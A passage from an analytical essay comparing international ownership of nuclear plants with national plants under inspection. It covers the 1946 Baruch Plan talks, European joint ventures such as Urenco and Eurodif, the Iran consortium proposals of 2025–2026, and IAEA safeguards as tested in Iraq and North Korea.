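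The proposals on searches dealt with hidden plants, which the 1946 scheme had handled weakly. The commission proposed letting the agency seek a warrant to search private or restricted places, which a domestic or international court would have to issue once the agency showed probable cause. It made 21 proposals on inspections and surveys, six of them on clandestine activities. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) lists aerial surveys among the methods and notes that military reservations were not exempt from inspection.

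A warrant protects a factory owner from arbitrary searches, which would have reassured Americans. It did little for a government that mainly feared foreigners seeing its military sites at all. The majority argued that an agency that owned the plants would need much less inspection than one that relied on inspection alone. That may be true of declared plants, where the agency's own staff would be at work every day. But the second report also called for very extensive powers to search for undeclared plants, so the Soviet Union would have had to accept both international ownership and searches, and it disliked both.

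### Who would go first

The plan also had to cover the transition from an American monopoly to an international one. Both governments accepted that this would take time, but each wanted the steps in the opposite order from the other.

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| First | The authority surveys and takes control of uranium and thorium everywhere | All states ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months |
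| Later | The United States hands over its plants and, at some unspecified stage, its bombs | States negotiate a system of control |
| If the process stops halfway | The United States has its bombs and knows much more about Soviet resources | The United States has no bombs and nobody has agreed to inspection |

Each order would have let the side that proposed it leave the process with an advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the early survey of Soviet resources as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could stop after learning a great deal and giving up very little. Wallace made the same complaint to Truman at the time. He thought the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ore, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

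The Soviet Union had a particular reason to keep the locations of its facilities secret. American planners in the late 1940s had immense difficulty choosing targets for an air attack because they knew so little about where those facilities were. Inspectors would have supplied much of the missing information. Some Americans openly favoured such an attack. The military analyst George Eliot argued in a 1949 book that the United States should tell Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or see its atomic plants bombed.

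American fears were reasonable as well. The army had discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946, while the Soviet Union kept large forces in Europe, and Vannevar Bush warned that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets militarily superior. Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm. The American stockpile was smaller than most people supposed. One American war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven, so even disclosing the true number would have been a significant concession.

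The two sacrifices also differed in how easily a government could reverse them. If the talks had collapsed after the United States dismantled its bombs, the country would still have had experienced engineers and, for most of the transition, the only working plants. Wu notes that Lilienthal's board offered Americans this reassurance. But a country that had shown foreigners its mines could not hide them again. The Soviet complaint was therefore stronger on this point, although a two-year rebuilding programme would have been little comfort to a government that had just lost its only counterweight to the Soviet army.

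In principle the two sides could have traded in small steps, a few bombs for each region surveyed, so that neither was ever far ahead. The negotiators never came close to such a schedule. When Soviet delegates asked when the bombs would be disposed of, they were told this would happen once the safeguards in operation clearly gave security to all. Delegates also failed to agree on the meaning of "destruction". The Americans wanted to take bombs apart and put the nuclear fuel to peaceful use under control, but the Soviet representative refused to discuss controlling the fuel separately from destroying the weapons. The third report, in May 1948, repeated the first report's paragraph on stages word for word.

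That paragraph also gave the UN commission the power to decide when each stage was complete, and the Soviet Union could count on one friendly vote there besides its own. So a body with a large majority on the American side would have decided when the United States should give up its weapons.

These problems would also have arisen under national ownership. A treaty that left every plant in national hands and relied on thorough inspection would still have had to settle whether the bombs would be given up before or after inspectors arrived.

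### What the votes were worth

At the end of December 1946 the commission adopted its first report by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It adopted the second in September 1947 by 10 votes to 1, with the Soviet Union opposed and Poland abstaining. In its third report, the commission recorded an impasse and asked to suspend the talks. In the summer of 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving all three reports, and that autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. The Assembly insisted that the commission keep talking, which it did to no effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and in November the Assembly agreed to suspend the commission's work.

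The resolution that passed by 40 votes to 6 did not bind the states that accepted it, so the vote does not prove that most states would accept international ownership. Most of these governments had no bomb, little prospect of affording one and no plants to surrender. Wu describes such a country's choice as either paying for its own weapons programme or getting controlled access to the technology on terms set by the only power that had it. Many of them were also friendly with that power. The votes show that international ownership was respectable, and that states with little to lose by it would support it in public. They are much weaker evidence of what states that expected to be able to build a bomb would accept, and the plan needed the consent of those states most.

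Even American consent was uncertain. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee agreed to confirm Baruch without a hearing only after Baruch promised in writing that there would be no agreement of any kind without Congress's consent. No treaty reached the Senate, so we don't know whether two-thirds of its members would have voted to hand Oak Ridge to an international agency.

### Too much sovereignty, or too much openness

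One explanation for the failure is that ownership requires states to give up more than inspection does, and there is decent evidence for this. Gromyko criticized ownership and management most harshly, and his government shifted towards some kind of inspection in 1947 but never towards ownership. American mine owners had no comparable objection to inspectors. The Soviet Union also abstained on the first report, which did not make ownership of mines mandatory and listed management as one possible safeguard among several, but voted against the second, which based its whole plan on ownership. The change in the vote is weak evidence, though, because much else happened in the nine months between the reports, including the Truman Doctrine and the Marshall Plan.

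The other explanation is that the Soviet Union would have refused any arrangement capable of catching it in a violation. It turned down resident inspectors and offered no way to search for undeclared plants, and without these, inspection of national programmes would not have been worth having. If a government rejects both international ownership and serious inspection, its refusal can't show which is harder to accept.

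Historical evidence about the two governments favours this second explanation. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945, opposed foreign inspection missions, and valued the talks for propaganda and for what they might reveal about the American programme. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The Americans were only somewhat more committed to an agreement. The people who drafted the 1946 report seem to have believed in it, but Baruch's delegation preferred no agreement to any substantial compromise, since failure would leave the United States dominant. By the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating mainly so that the Soviet Union would take the blame for failure. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the evidence on the Soviet side is thinner, but they think there were too many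 obstacles for better drafting to have produced a treaty.

Wu is more willing to blame the negotiators. In her account, American officials worked out what an effective system required but gave little thought to what Moscow could accept, partly because they expected their monopoly to last. She also mentions a suggestion that recognising Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere might have led Moscow to show some tolerance for foreign inspectors, although nobody can prove or disprove it. Even on this more hopeful view, the concession that mattered was letting foreigners in. Ownership mattered mainly because it would have let in more of them, with more authority.

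If Stalin was going to build a bomb whatever the terms, the talks would have failed with or without international ownership in the plan, so their failure is almost no evidence of whether ownership made consent harder to get. The majority never proposed leaving every plant in national hands, subject to resident inspectors and searches under warrant, which would have been a better test. Acheson had expected the Russians to refuse any such plan, and he was probably right.

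The talks do suggest what weaker arrangement states might have accepted. By 1947 the Soviet Union, the most closed of the great powers, was willing, at least on paper, to discuss periodic visits to declared plants and checks on their accounts. The majority rejected this as inadequate, which it was by the standards of Lilienthal's board, but it was fairly close to what most countries later accepted from the IAEA.

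## The record of jointly owned nuclear plants

After 1949 no government pursued the plan for a world monopoly, but several groups of European states built sensitive nuclear plants together. In *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, an essay first published in 1981, the American political scientist Lawrence Scheinman (2004) found that they did so mainly for economic and technical reasons, and that fear of the bomb played a much smaller part. None of the ventures required its members to give up national work on the same technology. The European record is therefore evidence about the value of joint ownership and operation, but not about the exclusive right, on which most of the argument in 1946 rested.

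| Plant | Owners | Who ran it | Who held the technology | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurochemic, in Belgium | Thirteen European countries | A joint staff | All the members | Trained its members and closed in the mid-1970s |
| Urenco, with plants in three countries | British, Dutch and West German partners | National companies in partnership, then one international company from 1993 | All three countries | Still enriches uranium, but lost its designs to a spy |
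| Eurodif, in France | France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran | France | France | Supplied its European partners but not Iran |

### Eurochemic and the cartel that followed it

Thirteen countries created Eurochemic in 1959 to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. They wanted to pool money and scientists, and each hoped to learn reprocessing, which was expensive but looked promising. The plant at Mol, in Belgium, began operating in 1966, and the members closed it in 1974 or early 1975. By then Europe had too much reprocessing capacity, and the members' chemical companies preferred to run their own experiments with help from their governments. The IAEA's experts add that Eurochemic found it hard to compete because it depended on many governments for money and decisions.

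People often cited Eurochemic's closure as proof that joint plants cannot last. Scheinman thinks they overlooked its purpose, because the members had set it up as a training centre and it did train them. This is a fair defence of the venture, but training the members also made it harder to limit the spread of know-how. They learned to extract plutonium and were free to build their own plants at home. Competition from larger national plants then helped to close the joint one.

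In October 1971 British, French and West German companies formed United Reprocessors, a cartel that owned no plants and mainly divided up the market. It soon persuaded the Germans to postpone a large commercial plant. By the time they returned to the plan, West German environmental groups were fighting it and the American government wanted further delay. Although its members were only trying to avoid a price war, the cartel may have done more to slow the spread of reprocessing than the jointly owned plant did.

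### Urenco's committee

Urenco enriches uranium in centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set it up under the Treaty of Almelo, which came into force in 1971. Each could have developed centrifuges for its own reactors, but not at a competitive price. They also had a political reason to cooperate. An enrichment plant on German soil was a delicate subject so soon after the war, so the partners put the first German-owned capacity in a joint plant in the Netherlands, with an international team.

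The company's managers make the commercial decisions. A Joint Committee of the three governments decides who may have the technology, which customers are suitable, what safeguards a sale requires and where major plants are built. The committee's decisions must be unanimous, so any one government can block them.

The Dutch used this power in the 1970s. In 1975 West Germany contracted to sell Brazil uranium that Urenco had enriched. IAEA inspectors would check the material, but the contract did not restrict Brazil from extracting plutonium from the used fuel and storing it. The Dutch government found this inadequate, and West Germany had to negotiate a new agreement, under which any such plutonium would go into an acceptable international storage system. Scheinman considers this a good example of what joint control can do, and notes that the dispute did not disrupt Urenco's ordinary business.

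The example also shows how narrow the veto was. The Dutch condition on the fuel mostly postponed the question, because no international plutonium storage system was ever created. In the same year West Germany agreed to sell Brazil the means to make more fuel, including reactors, a reprocessing plant and a different enrichment technology, which separates isotopes by forcing gas through a curved nozzle. Urenco did not own the nozzle process, so the Joint Committee had no say over it.

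Joint ownership of the plants declined over time. The partners had planned to invest equally in every plant, whichever country hosted it. But they disagreed about when to build and how to sell, and by the mid-1970s the host country was paying two-thirds. By about 1980 the host owned 90 per cent of each plant, and the other two partners shared the rest. Management also became more national. The partners dropped their plan for a single centrifuge design, since each had already spent heavily on its own.

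Joint control continued even though the partners gave up most of their shared ownership for more than a decade. The Joint Committee kept its full authority because its powers came from the treaty, not from shareholdings. A Dutch government with 5 per cent of a German plant could still stop a sale, so the safeguard that had worked in the Brazilian case survived. A reorganisation in 1993 brought the company back under one management.

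Resistance to seizure is harder to judge, since no host has tried to take over a Urenco plant. A member may leave the treaty on a year's notice. The IAEA's experts wrote that Urenco's arrangement could make it "extremely difficult" for one member to break out alone. They credited strong oversight of technology and staff, effective safeguards and the division of expertise between the countries. After the 1993 reorganisation, plant design went to Britain, centrifuge manufacturing to the Netherlands and research to Germany. But the experts conceded that a country that left could keep running the machines it already had, though it would struggle to build new ones.

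The existing machines would be enough for a host government that wanted a bomb quickly. The industry measures enrichment in separative work units, and in 2005 Urenco's three plants could do about 6 million of them a year. Producing the highly enriched uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes a little over 5,000 units, so an average Urenco plant did about one bomb's worth of separative work every day. A host would first have to rearrange the plant to reach weapons grade, and the experts estimated that a host with an established plant could have enough material for a bomb in as little as a few months. The division of labour would therefore hinder a government that planned to expand over several years much more than one that wanted a few weapons quickly.

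### How A. Q. Khan took the designs

In Urenco's most serious failure, a contractor's employee took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972. FDO soon let him visit the enrichment plant at Almelo, although his clearance did not cover it. In the autumn of 1974 he spent 16 days there translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge into Dutch. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs for Dutch and German machines and the names of their parts suppliers. Pakistan used both to build an enrichment plant at Kahuta, and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

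Much of the blame belongs to Dutch security, and the same failures could have happened at a purely national company. A Dutch firm, FDO, hired Khan, who was not a citizen of any partner country and had not come to Urenco through an exchange between them. Frits Veerman, a Dutch colleague, reported his suspicions to his superiors, with little effect. The Dutch security service did start to watch Khan, and FDO moved him to less sensitive work in 1975. Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to follow what he did.

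Purely national programmes have leaked technology too. The centrifuge that Urenco's partners developed owed a good deal to Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war who had worked on the Soviet design. The Soviet Union released him in 1956, and he rebuilt the machine in the United States and West Germany, largely from memory.

But the German documents were in the Netherlands only because the partners were sharing their work, which was also why they needed a translator. Staff in a laboratory where several nationalities work are also less likely to question a foreigner's presence. Poor Dutch vetting could expose Germany's secrets, however careful the Germans were at home.

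Urenco should be compared with the three separate national programmes that would have existed without it. Suppose, for illustration, that each country has a 10 per cent chance of letting a spy in over some period. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 27 per cent, whether or not they cooperate, but full sharing lets the spy take all three designs instead of one. Khan's case fits this fairly well. Dutch carelessness let him in, and joint operation increased what he was able to take. He could have taken the Dutch design anyway, because the Dutch had their own centrifuge programme before Urenco existed and would probably have used the same laboratory. But he would have been much less likely to get the German design, which was better and which Pakistan later adopted.

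### Eurodif's locked room

Eurodif avoided this problem by sharing almost none of its technology. It enriched uranium by diffusion, and only France knew how to make the porous barriers. Each partner invested in the French-run plant at Tricastin, in southern France, and received a matching share of the enriched uranium. The IAEA's experts thought this made Eurodif the better model for partners who don't yet know how to enrich uranium, and Urenco better for those who do.

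They also wrote that Eurodif restricted the risk of breakout, but the plant could hardly have tested this, because France, the host, had possessed nuclear weapons since 1960 and had no need to seize a civilian plant to get them. In a country without weapons, the same arrangement would leave the host with the plant, the staff and the secrets, and its partners with only their shares.

The partners had a weak position even in ordinary business. Italy had taken 23 per cent of the output, then built fewer reactors than it expected and had to keep paying for uranium it could not use. Some Italian politicians wanted to leave. In 1980 Italy negotiated its share down to 16 per cent, while the share of the French state company Cogema rose from 42 to 51 per cent, giving it majority control. Later, when the plant needed to change from barriers to centrifuges, the foreign shareholders could vote on the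 decision but could not examine the technical risks themselves and had to trust the host's confidential assessment.

Iran fared worse in Eurodif, the jointly owned enrichment plant in France. Under the Shah it acquired an indirect stake of about 10 per cent and lent the French atomic energy commission a billion dollars for the project. The revolutionary government that took power in 1979 cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear programme, stopped its payments and demanded the loan back. Years later it asked for its share of the uranium, and France refused to deliver any. The two governments settled the financial dispute in 1991, and Iran recovered most of its money and kept its shares, but it never received enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as a reason not to depend on a plant in another country. France can argue that Iran broke the contract first,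 but the case does show that a shareholder can get its share of the product only if the host country is willing to ship it.

Governments are still trying to let a country have enrichment without learning how the technology works. The United States and Saudi Arabia have drawn up a nuclear cooperation agreement that includes a two-year study of enrichment, possibly up to 5 per cent and on Saudi soil. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, press reports suggested that the Americans would seek a "black box" arrangement, in which Saudi staff could not see inside the equipment, but the agreement contains no such terms. A black box would protect the know-how better than Urenco did, but the machines would still be on Saudi territory if the two governments fell out.

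### Legal title in Europe and Kazakhstan

Two other arrangements come close to testing the effect of legal ownership alone. Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty, which six European states signed in 1957, gives the European Atomic Energy Community ownership of plutonium and enriched uranium in civil use. On paper, this is very close to what Lilienthal's board wanted for nuclear fuel. But Article 87 gives anyone who lawfully holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, and power companies treat it as their own. The Community does not own material for defence, so France, a founding member, could test a bomb in 1960.

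Euratom does have real powers to inspect the companies' accounts and penalize those that break the rules. But these powers come from other parts of the treaty and would work just as well if the companies owned their fuel outright. Member states gave the Community legal title to the fuel without much argument, probably because they gave up so little by doing so.

The IAEA owns a stock of enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, held in a fuel bank at a metallurgical plant in the east of the country. The bank received its uranium in 2019. It holds up to 90 tonnes, enriched to just under 5 per cent, enough to run a large reactor for about three years. A country with a good safeguards record can buy fuel from the bank at the market price if its supply breaks down for political reasons. The plant's staff look after the uranium cylinders under Kazakh safety rules. Donors, including the American investor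 Warren Buffett, paid for the bank.

Legal title matters more here than in Euratom's case, since it gives the IAEA the right to decide who receives the fuel. But the bank has little influence on who builds enrichment plants. In 2005 the IAEA's experts assumed that a country with a guaranteed fuel supply would probably have to renounce enrichment and reprocessing. Many developing countries objected to anything that might weaken their right to enrich, and when the agency's board approved the bank in 2010, it did not require countries to renounce either activity. A country can therefore use the bank as insurance and still build its own enrichment plant. Nobody bought fuel from the bank in its first years, as one would expect of insurance in a market with plenty of suppliers.

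### What the IAEA's experts concluded in 2005

Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, appointed the expert group in June 2004, after Khan's network had become public and Iran had admitted to nuclear work it had hidden from inspectors. He asked the group to analyse the options for joint arrangements at both ends of the fuel cycle, from enrichment to waste, set out the incentives for and against them, and review past experience. The group sorted the options into three types. In the first, suppliers, governments or the agency guarantee fuel, but nobody shares a plant. In the second, existing national plants become multinational. In the third, countries build new joint plants, as they did with Urenco and Eurodif.

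The group compared each option with a national plant under current safeguards, which is the right baseline for deciding between ownership and inspection. It did not score or rank the options. Its findings on the main risks look roughly like this:

| Risk | How a joint plant can help | Where it fails or makes things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion of material | Staff of several nationalities can watch one another | They may collude |
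| Theft | One well-guarded site can replace several | Security depends on the guards and barriers at the site |
| Spread of know-how | The host can keep the technology to itself, as in Eurodif | Wider access gives partners skills they can use at home |
| A secret parallel programme | Strong inspections can reduce the danger | The declared plant gives cover for training, purchases and research |
| Breakout | Shared tasks and foreign staff make seizure harder and more obvious | A host that lacked the technology gains a working plant |

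The entry on secret programmes matters most, because hidden plants were also the weakest part of the 1946 plan. Inspectors look for undeclared enrichment partly by collecting traces of uranium from surfaces and the surroundings. These traces are hard to explain in a country with no enrichment industry, but a country that hosts a joint plant can easily attribute them to that plant, along with its orders of specialised parts and its trained engineers. In the terms of the earlier invented example, hosting a lawful plant raises the rate of innocent alarms. The 1946 plan also allowed plants on national territory, but under the authority's exclusive right, everyone working in them would have answered to the authority. A voluntary joint plant has no such rule.

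The group also worried that a host country might seize a plant. Its members thought that expelling the foreign workforce would alienate the partners and give them early warning, which they hoped would come within the three months' notice that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires before a state withdraws. They suggested that host countries could promise not to withdraw, or agree that if they did, inspections would continue and they would return the equipment. A government that has decided to build a bomb may break those promises too. Breaking them would at least give its partners a clear legal ground for acting, though Hancock's doubt about whether governments act on clear evidence applies here as well.

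The group seems mistaken in suggesting that the IAEA could perhaps inspect joint plants less intensively because the foreign staff would already provide some oversight. Those staff work for a company that wants to sell uranium, and their governments may not want to embarrass a business partner. They are worth having in addition to inspectors, but if they replace some of the inspection, the joint plant may end up no better watched than a national one.

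The group did not think states would soon agree to make joint plants compulsory. It thought a binding rule would have to apply to all countries, including those with nuclear weapons, which would first have to take further steps towards disarmament. The rule might also require a treaty ending the production of material for bombs, and no such treaty exists more than twenty years later.

### Who controls the product

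Scheinman argued in 1981 that joint ownership, management or operation do not by themselves give significant protection against the spread of weapons. That protection depends on who controls the material the plant produces. If five countries jointly own a reprocessing plant and each may take its share of the plutonium home, the plant supplies all five with material for bombs, even if a mixed staff runs it and no plutonium is ever lost. A joint plant could even do harm by making it respectable to start reprocessing before anyone needed to.

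The European cases mostly support Scheinman. In the Brazilian sale, the treaty gave the Dutch the power to make their demand, which concerned what would happen to the plutonium. Shared ownership didn't prevent Khan's theft. Euratom owns a vast quantity of plutonium and enriched uranium but lets the holders decide how to use it. Still, Scheinman's rule works better for plutonium than for enrichment. Uranium that Urenco delivers at 4 per cent enrichment can't be made into a bomb without further enrichment. The greater danger is the centrifuge, which a host country could use for a forbidden purpose and a spy could copy.

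Scheinman nevertheless favoured joint plants, for a reason similar to the "red light" of 1946. If a country can get reliable fuel at a fair price from a plant it partly owns, it has fewer innocent reasons to build its own, and other governments can draw firmer conclusions if it does. This signal is weaker than under an exclusive right, because national plants are still legal. It also depends on the joint plant being reliable, and Iran's experience with Eurodif gave it the kind of excuse for building its own plant that joint plants are meant to remove.

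Persuading countries to join is difficult even among allies. In 1971 the United States offered to share its enrichment technology with a multinational group if the members committed to building a plant before they saw any classified information. Scheinman describes this as buying "a pig in a poke". The Europeans refused because they suspected that the Americans wanted to prevent competition, though they did not object to joint ownership itself. The United States dropped the worst conditions in 1974, but by then Urenco was operating and Eurodif was getting started, and neither wanted a distraction. The order of the steps mattered a great deal, as it had in the talks of the 1940s.

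Scheinman was least sure whether the European experience would apply to poorer countries that trusted one another less. If all the joint plants were in rich countries, he expected poorer ones to see the arrangement as a way of keeping them behind. If a joint plant were in a country that others distrusted, they would worry that the host would seize it. Iran and the United States ran into this problem in 2025.

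### A consortium for Iran

In the spring of 2025 President Trump insisted that Iran must not enrich uranium at all, while Iran insisted on continuing on its own soil. Both sides considered a regional consortium as a way out. Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* described an American proposal under which Iran, the United States, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and perhaps Turkey might jointly supply fuel to civilian programmes in the region, under IAEA inspection. Iran would stop work at its underground plants for an agreed period and temporarily reduce its enrichment above ground to 3 per cent.

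The proposal was unclear about where the consortium's plant would be. This vagueness was useful at first but could not last. It let the United States say that a group of countries would be enriching uranium, and it let Iran say that it had kept enrichment on its territory. A senior Iranian official told Axios that a consortium inside Iran might be worth considering, but that one outside was "certainly doomed to fail".

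A plant outside Iran, in Oman for example, would have put Iran in the position it had held in Eurodif, with a share in an enterprise that another government could shut down. If the plant had been in Iran, the host country would already have known how to enrich uranium, partly thanks to Khan. Foreign engineers would have seen the declared work every day, which is more than inspectors can do. But the engineers could also have taken what they learned back to Saudi Arabia, the Emirates or Turkey, and the plant would have given cover to any secret work elsewhere in the country, a serious risk given Iran's history with inspectors. The partners could also have done little to stop Iran from expelling them.

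Having Saudi, Emirati and perhaps American engineers at the enrichment plant would also have made it much harder to bomb, an effect that rarely comes up in the European cases. This would have given Iran some protection and reduced the United States' ability to threaten an attack. Whether this makes the arrangement safer depends on whether a host is more likely to enrich for a bomb when it feels threatened or when it feels secure.

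Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, before the next round of talks, and American aircraft bombed the underground plant at Fordow on 22 June. Mint's *IAEA chief says Iran's nuclear sites will be inspected* reported a year later that inspectors had not had access to Iran's enrichment sites since that twelve-day war. The consortium was still only a proposal when the United States and Israel began a second, longer war on 28 February 2026.

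According to press reports, the terms the United States and Iran have discussed during this war involve no jointly owned plant. In June 2026 American officials read out an interim deal that set dilution on site under IAEA supervision as the minimum method for dealing with Iran's enriched uranium, according to ETV Bharat's *US Says Iran Agrees To Dilute Uranium Under Peace Deal* (2026). The deal allowed 60 days for talks on a final agreement. Within days the two sides were arguing over inspection. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the deal plainly required it, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said Iran would decide about access only in a final agreement and after the other side had ended its sanctions.

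No final agreement followed. The Business Times' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026) reports that Trump rejected a seven-step Iranian plan to end the war in September, and that in early November Iran still refused to discuss its nuclear programme until it had verified that the United States had met its conditions. A few days later Iran was reviewing new proposals from Qatar. The Saudi channel Al Arabiya, citing unnamed sources, said that the United States had agreed to let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent on its own territory. Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, adds that Iran would reduce the enrichment of its 60 per cent stockpile, possibly with another country's help, and that inspectors would return under conditions not yet specified.

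If the report is accurate, the United States moved from seeking a complete ban to accepting a national plant with a cap and inspectors. The cap is the same one Iran accepted in its 2015 agreement with the major powers, and it would still leave Iran with a large head start towards weapons-grade uranium. Negotiators apparently found this easier to agree on than a plant with several owners. However, a government trying to end a war tends to choose whatever it can set up fastest, and a multinational company takes years to build.

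Even on these simpler terms, the negotiations had stalled over the enriched stockpile by 21 November, and the mediators were warning of renewed fighting, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Vice President JD Vance met Emirati and Qatari officials at the White House in early December, but they reached no significant agreement. Anews' *Vance meets UAE and Qatari officials as Iran diplomatic contacts continue* (2026) reported on 5 December that contacts with Tehran continue through both countries, but Trump has said that the United States no longer needs a deal.

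## The record of national nuclear plants under international inspection

In November 2026, the United States reportedly accepted a national plant with foreign inspectors for Iran, the kind of arrangement Lilienthal's board rejected eighty years earlier. Most of the world has adopted this arrangement. The IAEA began work in 1957, and since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspectors. In June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force.

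The board had expected inspectors to cause resentment. Governments avoided most of it by agreeing to much less inspection than the board had in mind.

### From the declaration to the Security Council

A country first gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors then visit to confirm that each plant matches its design, since an extra pipe or door could let someone remove material unseen.

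The operator keeps accounts of the plant's nuclear material. The opening stock, plus what arrives and minus what leaves, should equal the closing stock. About once a year the staff count everything, and inspectors weigh and measure a selection of the containers. The accounts almost never balance exactly, because some uranium sticks to the pipes and every instrument has some error. If a large reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, nobody can rule out a loss of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. International ownership would not remove this uncertainty, because the owner would have the same instruments.

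Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. If a seal is intact, the inspector doesn't need to measure the container's contents again, and a camera above a storage pond records anyone who moves spent fuel.

Centrifuge plants need special rules because owners want to protect their trade secrets and the IAEA would rather its inspectors did not learn how to build the machines. The agency's experts describe a compromise in which inspectors mostly check the uranium going in and out, but can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to look at the piping, measure radiation and wipe surfaces for dust. A laboratory can measure the enrichment of single particles in that dust, and an owner who had declared 4 per cent enrichment would have to explain particles at 60 per cent.

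When a country's explanations don't satisfy the agency, the agency's 35-state Board of Governors can declare the country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

The agency also has to decide how large a loss matters. Its threshold, the "significant quantity", is roughly the amount a country would need for one bomb, allowing for waste in manufacture. The IAEA (2026) aims to detect the diversion of that much highly enriched uranium within a month, because a country could turn it into a weapon quickly. It allows more time for material that is harder to use in a bomb.

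| Material | Significant quantity | Time for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

### Ten days a year at each site

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications on the ground, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It collected nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired over 2,800 satellite images. Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate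 access*.

That is an average of about ten days a year at each site. Lilienthal's board had used a figure of 300 inspectors for one diffusion plant. If each worked 220 days a year, they would put in 66,000 days, nearly five times the IAEA's current worldwide total. A big reprocessing plant gets far more inspection than a small store, and cameras now do work that the board would have given to people. Even so, the board and the IAEA's members meant very different things by inspection.

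Inspection is also cheap. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) gives nuclear verification 171.4 million euros for 2026, or 39 per cent of the agency's regular operating budget. This is less than a million euros for each state with an agreement. Member states refused to raise the budget even in line with inflation, although the agency is responsible for more nuclear material than ever. Many also pay late. The EU complained that members still owed 124.2 million euros, nearly a third of their regular contributions for 2025.

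### Iraq's old machines

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq started a large secret programme to enrich uranium. The inspectors discovered its scale only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere in the country. Most of the plants were at secret sites, but some of the programme's laboratories were at Tuwaitha itself, close to buildings that inspectors had been visiting for years.

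Iraq's main method separated isotopes with huge electromagnets, as the Manhattan Project had done at Oak Ridge. The Americans had abandoned this method after the war and published much of the technology. Lilienthal's board had worried that inspectors might not know about a new device. Iraq's method was well known, but foreign experts had stopped thinking of it as a danger because hardly any of them expected a government to revive it. The inspectors had no right to search for it anyway.

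Iraq also planned to divert material from a declared site. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it decided to make a single bomb from the highly enriched fuel for its research reactors. Inspectors came about every six months, and Iraq hoped to extract the uranium between visits. They came in November 1990 and found all the fuel in place. Allied bombing began in January 1991, before Iraq had extracted anything. Iraq admitted to the plan only in 1995, after a senior official defected.

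Foreign staff working at the reactors every day would have obstructed this plan much more than inspectors who visited twice a year. They would also have been in danger, because Iraq was holding foreigners hostage that autumn at sites it expected the Americans to bomb.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium at its Yongbyon nuclear centre, all of it in 1990. Inspectors took samples to check the date. Some of the plutonium in a sample slowly decays into americium. Separation removes americium, so the amount present shows how long ago the separation took place. The samples had several different ages, so North Korea had evidently separated plutonium more than once and might have had much more than it admitted.

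American satellite images suggested that North Korea had two undeclared waste stores. When the IAEA asked to examine them in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor while inspectors watched. In December 2002 it expelled the inspectors, and a month later it announced its withdrawal again and did not reverse it. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

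The forbidden plutonium came from a declared site, and a small team of visiting inspectors caught the false declaration within months. Governments then had clear evidence but no easy way to act on it, as Hancock had feared in 1946. An international staff working at Yongbyon from the beginning might have prevented the earlier plutonium separation. North Korea could have expelled that staff in 2002 as easily as it expelled the inspectors, although a plant that depended on foreigners' expertise would have taken longer to restart.

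### Iran, before and after the bombing

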